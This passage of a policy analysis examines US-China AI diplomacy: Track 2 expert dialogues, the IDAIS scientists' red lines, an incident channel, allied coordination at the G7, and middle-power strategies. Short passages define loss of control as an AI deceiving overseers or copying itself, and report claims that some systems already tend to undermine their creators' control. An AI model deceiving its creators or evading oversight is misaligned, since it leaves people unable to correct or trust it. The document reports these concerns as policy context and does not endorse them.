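The glossary could also help officials decide what the new incident channel is for. It defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. It does not specify how serious a case must be before one government should call the other. Its definition of catastrophic risk would be far too high a threshold, because it requires permanent harm to at least a fifth of a nation's population or the loss of half its infrastructure or livable environment.

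In February 2025 the teams discussed 20 more risk-related terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). A year later they were still clarifying "loss of control". This pace is not unusual, since the five recognised nuclear powers took about ten years to produce a joint glossary of nuclear terms, but AI changes faster than nuclear weapons do.

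### Did the experts influence Lima?

In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Biden and Xi endorsed the idea in Lima seven months later. This timing is the best evidence that the dialogue shaped the Lima statement.

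There is little further evidence that the dialogue influenced the presidents' agreement. The United States had already adopted a broader rule in 2022, so American officials hardly needed the experts to suggest one. The dialogue is more likely to have helped by showing them that Beijing might agree, or by giving Chinese officials time to get used to the wording. Kahl says only that he is proud that the presidents endorsed a principle the experts had agreed on. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation supports the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary, but it came out four months after Brookings had reported the experts' agreement.

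Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says that the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings helped to prepare the official talks in Geneva. But Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in those meetings, called the Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. An article in China-US Focus later proposed that governments authorise Track 2 talks to settle such questions before officials meet.

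The influence of unofficial talks is hard to prove because they are deniable. A government that borrows an idea from them has little reason to say so, and participants are inclined to believe that their work mattered. It is easier to trace how an idea might reach officials. Kahl went from the Pentagon to the dialogue, and other American participants could later join the government. On the Chinese side, Tsinghua CISS does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. Other groups send advice directly to governments. A separate dialogue on the digital economy met in Beijing in October 2025 and drew up recommendations for both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

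Officials also give the experts new material. According to Tsinghua CISS, when the teams met in Dubai a year after Lima, they began their discussion of AI and nuclear weapons with the leaders' statement. Members of both teams have since published further ideas. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl suggests that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He also wants them to agree on ways to check that a voice or message on a crisis line is not an AI fake. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua participant, warns in the same exchange that human control is often symbolic, because the person in charge merely approves what the machine proposes.

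These ideas still need official support. In October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that a "green light from the top" in China matters even when official talks achieve little at first (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). He suggested that the incident channel begin with "selective sharing", in which each side passes on limited information before the two negotiate what they must disclose.

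### Scientists and their red lines

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams consist mainly of security specialists, while the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading experts on the technology itself. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit.

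At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
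- deceive its creators.

Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave room for argument, and a developer would need agreed tests to know whether a model had crossed a line. AI systems soon crossed the line on deception. In Shanghai in July 2025, many of the same scientists declared that some systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for red lines that an international body could verify.

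The scientists had already suggested such a body in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* said the body could eventually enforce standards by making market access depend on compliance. The statement also called for incident reporting, two years before Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel. There is no public evidence that either government took the idea from the scientists.

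The latest statement, from London, warns that within a year people with little technical skill will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists were partly following the politicians on this point, since Bessent had named non-state actors as a subject for official talks in May.

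The scientists do reach officials. According to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after writing them, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Officials might well say that out of politeness to a visiting Nobel laureate or Turing Award winner. The dialogues may have a more lasting effect on the Chinese scientists' standing at home. The Carnegie Endowment argues that taking part in international forums and statements helped prominent Chinese scientists make AI safety a legitimate policy concern.

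### What is safe to discuss

American critics of these meetings worry that participants will give away something valuable. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two dangers. Experts might share knowledge, including some safety research, that helps a rival build more powerful systems, or they might reveal how capable their own country's systems already are.

| Subject | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
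|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from outside audits and red-teaming | Details that reveal a model's design or training data |
| Regulation | Whether one regulator or several should be in charge | Dangers seen in unreleased models |
| Red lines | What it would mean to comply | Experiments with unreleased models |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should withhold results | How a company protects its model weights |
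| Safety research | Preventing accidents when several AI systems interact | Training methods that also make a model more useful |

An expert can reveal a secret without stating it. If someone mentions that an American company has begun testing its models for a particular danger, Chinese listeners may conclude that the models are close to posing it. A speaker who talks mostly about cyberattacks may give the impression that their country's models have improved at hacking. Some participants may also share secrets deliberately because they think it will build trust.

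The two dialogues have mostly kept to safer material. The American glossary relies largely on published government documents, and the scientists publish their statements. Private conversations are harder to judge, and Guest and Williams do not examine the risk that attending a meeting exposes participants to spying. Delegates can reduce that risk by leaving their usual laptops at home and agreeing beforehand which unpublished results they will not mention.

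### Who attends, and whom they represent

Chinese participants are not independent of the state. Tsinghua CISS works for ministries, and its 2024 team list includes two retired senior colonels and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Americans cannot easily tell whether a participant with such ties is giving a private opinion or an official message. But those ties also make the dialogue useful, because Chinese scholars can carry ideas to the government only if officials listen to them.

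Members of the Chinese team do not always agree. Lu doubts that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities across most tasks, while his colleague Xiao Qian describes a fierce debate about it within China. On politics they stay closer to the official line. In a 2026 essay, Xiao urges Washington to change its mindset but asks for no comparable change in Beijing. American participants can reasonably give more weight to what their counterparts say about technology than about China's intentions.

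Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complain that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI come from foreign policy or the military, and that few are scientists or company representatives. The Tsinghua team's list, which includes Sun, supports this. Of the 17 people named, one runs an engineering laboratory and none is listed as an employee of an AI company.

The scientists' dialogues have a wider membership. The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show how many people signed each of the first four statements and how many were signing for the first time.

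| Meeting | Signatories | Signing for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 15 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 11 |

Fifty-eight people signed at least one statement, and only six signed all four. They include the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, a co-founder of another, StepFun, and a researcher at Anthropic. The group therefore varies somewhat from meeting to meeting, although a core of regulars organizes most of the meetings.

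The circle of Chinese experts with political connections is smaller. Fu Ying helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, signed three of the four IDAIS statements and is the public champion of CnAISDA, China's AI safety association. Her old centre at Tsinghua also held four rounds of talks with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). People who know each other can talk more frankly, and Xiao credits the teams' consistency with keeping the dialogue going through bad periods. But if a few people retired or lost favour in Beijing, several channels could weaken at once.

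## Does working through allies make dialogue with Beijing safer?

Contact between Washington and Beijing on AI depends on two presidents, a few trade negotiators and a small circle of experts. Advocates of a multi-track approach want to widen that contact, starting with a common position among allies. They hope this will make talks less likely to give away technology, divide the allies or collapse over an unrelated dispute.

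### Five claims and who makes them

The argument has five premises:

1. Some risks from AI cannot be reduced without China.
2. A government that talks to Beijing alone may leak technology and face attacks at home, and Beijing can tie AI to other disputes or play that government off against its partners.
3. Governments that agree among themselves first are harder to divide and have more to offer.
4. Beijing pays a lower political price for taking part when a third country is the host.
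5. Different problems suit different channels.

Few people defend all five. Singer argues mainly that the danger is shared and that Britain can act as a go-between. No government wants a terrorist to be able to build a biological weapon, whichever country made the model, and Britain brought both the United States and China to Bletchley. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council in Washington, call for coalitions and compatible standards at a time when they see old alliances weakening.

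Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI* (2023) recommended engagement for a different reason, to learn from Chinese regulators, who had already decided whether to license AI services and whether one agency should supervise them. Western governments were still debating both questions. The article acknowledged that meeting China's internet regulator could lend legitimacy to censorship, and suggested including other Chinese agencies and experts to offset that risk.

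Camp and Bachman recommend direct talks on military AI, a leaders' summit and more technical experts in unofficial dialogues. They suggest working with Britain and Japan mainly as a fallback in case cooperation with China fails, rather than as a way to engage Beijing.

The Chinese scholar Ren (2025) also favours using several channels, but an allied bloc is not one of them. In *China’s Approach to AI Development and Governance*, Ren describes Beijing as working through international organisations, global summits and bilateral talks, and wants developing countries to have a stronger voice.

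*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, would reverse the order. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council, which other powerful states may join later. The proposal's reasoning is that fewer parties can respond faster. They probably can decide faster, but a limit on computing power would also need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where companies make the chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Allies have to come in early when a measure depends on something they control, which is not the case for a warning line between two capitals.

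Involving allies might also reassure Beijing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States develop frontier AI jointly with its allies. A rival could fear that a purely American project would let one leader secretly order a surprise attack using advanced AI. Such an order would be harder to keep secret if several governments had to consent. However, Beijing might see the joint project as a larger hostile alliance.

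### What happened in earlier cases

| Case | Who began it | Had allies agreed first? | Did China join? | What changed in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | United States | No | No | Leaders exchanged messages in crises |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | United States | No; 11 NATO members copied it later | No; it agreed only to consultations, in 1998 | Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 |
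| Nuclear suppliers, 1975 | Seven supplier states | Yes, with the Soviet Union | In 2004 | Stricter Chinese export rules, but more reactors for Pakistan |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States and Soviet Union | Partly; NATO had deployed missiles | No | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles |
| Missile-export club, 1987 | The G7 countries | Yes | No; its 2004 application failed | China stopped selling complete missiles, but parts still leave the country |
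| COCOM embargo | United States, Britain and France | Yes | No | No restraint in China's own exports |
| Promise on commercial hacking, 2015 | United States | No; allies copied it later | Yes | Hacking fell for a time |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Britain | No | Yes | Little that anyone can trace |
| AI testing network, 2024 | Britain and United States | Yes | No | Members test jointly; a Chinese laboratory uses British software |
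| Military AI summits, from 2023 | Netherlands | No | First text only | None visible |
| Geneva weapons talks, from 2014 | Treaty members | No | Yes | No limit on any weapon |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States and China | Partly; Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022 | Yes | Outsiders cannot tell |
| UN dialogue on AI, 2026 | General Assembly | No | Yes | None yet |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | United States | No | Yes | No public sign that it is working |
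| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, from 2019 | Researchers | No | Chinese experts did | Two glossaries; perhaps some influence on Lima |

Most of the measures that had the quickest effect began between two governments, and allies later copied some of them. But this comparison makes direct talks look better than they should, because a hotline requires little of either side, while the nuclear and missile export-control groups wanted China to give up profitable exports.

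Agreement among allies helped most when someone also had something to trade. China could quickly copy the nuclear suppliers' control list, but the reward, access to American reactor technology, came from Washington. NATO's new missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain in the 1980s. COCOM's members agreed on long lists of banned goods but offered Moscow and Beijing nothing. A common position on AI would probably also achieve little unless the allies had decided what to offer Beijing in return.

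The worry that AI talks with Beijing will become tied to other issues is justified. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), the White House announced the incident channel along with Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs and two pandas for an American zoo. If the trade deal fails, the channel could suffer too. But unrelated disputes also affect larger forums. Russia's dispute with the European Union held up the weapons talks in Geneva, and a row over Greenland overshadowed the military AI summit in Spain.

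Having several channels makes it less likely that one quarrel will end all contact. For example, the Brookings–Tsinghua experts kept meeting after the official talks lapsed in 2024. This is a better reason to have several channels than the hope that any one of them will be unaffected by politics.

A large forum gives less protection against political attacks at home. Liz Truss criticised Rishi Sunak for inviting China to the Bletchley summit, even though more than two dozen other countries took part. Cheung (2023), in *The Race to Regulate*, also reports considerable objections from the United States, the EU and Japan. The summit therefore produced its joint text without the allied agreement that is supposed to come first. Working in a group doesn't prevent leaks either. Every extra government that sees a sensitive test could leak it, so members would have to agree beforehand on what to keep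 from Beijing and from one another.

A third-country host seems to help most when neither rival wants to be the one to request a meeting. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit before the United States and China had held any official talks on AI. But China attended the later summit in Seoul without signing the joint statement. By late 2026 Trump and Xi were visiting each other's countries, so there was less need for a go-between.

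### Would a prior agreement drive China away?

Chinese critics see allied coordination as containment. Ren writes that Beijing considers it harmful to treat AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy. China may prefer to build its own institutions if the allies write rules and then present them to it, as it did in July 2026 with WAICO and a separate initiative for testing models. Tanner and colleagues note that China presented itself at the WAICO launch as a partner, in contrast to an exclusive club.

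WAICO probably had other causes. The Chinese initiative behind it predates the Bletchley summit, and China has commercial reasons to want such an organisation whatever the allies do. The Chinese testing initiative is better evidence for the objection, because it came after the allied network had developed methods without China for more than a year.

The history of the nuclear suppliers suggests that China can accept rules it did not write, if the text is useful and nobody makes it choose sides. Washington has considered making countries choose. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries behind an American statement on AI in June. The draft, which Reuters reported in August, says countries cannot combine Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".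 Reuters could not confirm whether the department would send it.

The draft does not name China, but its obvious target is WAICO. Its wording could also cover a project run by Europe and Japan. Kazakhstan, which signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO, would have to leave one of them. Countries that belong to both groups are the best placed to carry ideas between them, and a rule like this would end that dual membership.

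### Évian and the quarrel over American models

When G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, a common position on AI looked less likely than usual. Anthropic had recently extended access to its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered it to cut off all foreigners from Mythos 5 and the more limited Fable 5 (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

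The order came three days before the G7 summit. Emmanuel Macron, the host, called the restriction a "bad thing" (Arab News, *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, Associated Press).

On the last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller companies such as Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use the most advanced American models, partly to defend themselves against rivals such as China, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The allies were trying to regain access they had just lost, so much of their effort went into negotiating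 with Washington.

The written results were modest. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities further, and the group's cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice. They also encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The paragraph does not mention China or propose anything to offer Beijing.

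Bitter (2026) takes a more favourable view in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reporting that the leaders also agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. But Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' texts left out the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary scheme for AI companies to report on their safety practices, even though ministers had updated it only a month earlier.

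The allies disagree about much more than access to Mythos. Since 2025 the United States has opposed the UN's scientific panel, which Britain and the EU supported, and refused to endorse military principles that Britain, France and Germany accepted. Even when American and British experts met to discuss competition with China, Aspen Digital found that they shared priorities but differed significantly in approach. A single allied policy on China and AI is therefore unlikely under the current US administration. A common form for reporting cyberattacks is more realistic, because the G7's experts already have instructions to share information and no government would have to change its views on global governance.

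### Acting without Washington

Some proposals would have middle powers, roughly meaning capable states below the two leaders, act without waiting for the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have never agreed on a definition of the term. Carney promoted the idea at Davos in January 2026. Emerson (2026), in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, argues that the United States, China and Russia are all failing the world and wants the EU to play a major part. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths.

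Most of these plans aim to reduce dependence on American technology and concern China only indirectly. Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the cost of large training runs, computing power and testing, while each keeps control of its own applications. They would focus on robots and industrial systems for places such as hospitals and power grids, where customers may care more about who controls the system than about its price.

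The plan would probably need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. Japan's new Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so still depend on American export rules. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* presents a more hopeful case that pooled computing power could produce frontier models within a few years. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

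Most allies currently have no frontier model to bargain with, but Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, memory and materials that American companies depend on. Winter-Levy argues that controlling a bottleneck in the supply chain would help a middle power in almost any future, and most of all if AI advances fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives.

Brookings advises against using these supplies as a threat, because Washington could retaliate by placing conditions on advanced chips or applying pressure through security ties. Caffarra (2026) is more scathing in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, and expects building European industry around American models would only deepen its dependence.

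Such bottlenecks also give the allies more influence over Washington than over Beijing. China already cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. The allies could offer to sell these machines, but that would undermine the American controls that several allies help to enforce.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would use trade more aggressively. A coalition would restrict trade with countries outside it, including superpowers, until they accepted a system of verification. Its members would have to stay united while their two largest trading partners, the United States and China, retaliated. COCOM's members quarrelled and cheated even though the United States was on their side, so it is hard to see how this coalition would hold together against both powers.

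*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technically capable states can mediate and certify when the great powers cannot verify each other's AI. Such a state could, for example, run the same safety test on an American and a Chinese model and let both sides check the scoring. It would need good engineers and the trust of both governments, and it would have to withstand pressure from whichever one supplied its chips.

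### Leaders' meetings and the risk of stalling

Trump and Xi achieved more on AI in 2026 than the G7 or the UN did, since they at least agreed on an incident channel. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that rivalry reduces international texts on AI to minimal pledges, such as the voluntary reports of the Hiroshima process. Direct talks can also start small. In *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, MacCarthy suggests exchanging information about risks and ways of assessing them, without expecting an agreement at first.

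This is a good reason not to delay direct talks until the allies agree. If Washington had insisted on a common G7 position before proposing the incident channel in September, the channel might not exist. But an agreement between two leaders may not outlast them. The Geneva talks of 2024 ended after the American administration changed, while the testing network and the scientific report that began at Bletchley continued.

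Beijing may also use talks to gain time while its companies catch up. Holding talks in several forums could make this easier, since a government can refer an awkward question to the slowest one. China supports a treaty on autonomous weapons in principle but does not want one yet, and Washington has also resisted binding rules on these weapons.

Stalling does the most harm if the other side stops protecting itself while it waits. So far, the United States has avoided this by continuing to tighten its chip controls during talks. The allies could also judge talks by setting small tasks with deadlines. A test call on the incident line, for instance, would take an afternoon and give away no technology. If Beijing kept postponing it, Washington would learn something about Beijing's intentions.

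### A division of labour

Incident warnings should go directly between Washington and Beijing, because a warning about an attack in progress cannot wait for other governments to approve it. But allies will also need their own channels to Beijing. Without one, if criminals used a Chinese model against hospitals in Germany, Berlin would have to ask Washington to pass on its message, and Beijing might wonder what Washington had added. Germany, Britain and Japan could each ask China for the same arrangement, much as NATO members copied the naval agreement.

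All of these lines should use the same form, or governments may describe the same attack differently. The G7's cyber experts could draft it from the incident categories of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Because Britain talks to both Washington and Beijing, Chatham House would like it to rally middle powers behind compatible systems of this kind. The UN could then offer the form to every country, since Beijing would find it easier to accept from the UN than from the G7.

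The allied network is the best place to start on model testing, because it has working methods and its staff can settle technical arguments that diplomats cannot. Singapore could run the less sensitive tests with Chinese partners, while the network's members kept the tests for hacking and biological weapons to themselves. If Washington and Beijing ever want to discuss their secret models, they will have to do so directly.

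Military use of AI also needs direct talks, because only Washington and Beijing can make promises about their own forces. An official dialogue could build on the Lima statement, as Camp and Bachman propose, after unofficial experts have tried out the wording. Including allies in the talks would probably make Beijing more suspicious, but Washington should consult them before each round. If the two powers agreed to keep their patrol drones a certain distance apart, the rule would not cover Japanese drones in the same waters, and a Chinese operator might mistake one for an American drone breaking the rule. Tokyo would need to know about the rule early enough to negotiate a matching one. The Geneva weapons talks can work on rules for every army, but they are too slow for the two powers to wait for them.

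Help for poorer countries fits best at the UN, where the United States and China can contribute to the same programme without negotiating with each other, and recipients do not have to choose between them. China already belongs to the UN's network for capacity-building. The allies could add tests in local languages for the models these countries use, many of which are Chinese. A health ministry in Kenya could then check a model before its clinics relied on it, and report any faults on the common form. Direct talks between Washington and Beijing would help little here, because the two are competing for the same customers.
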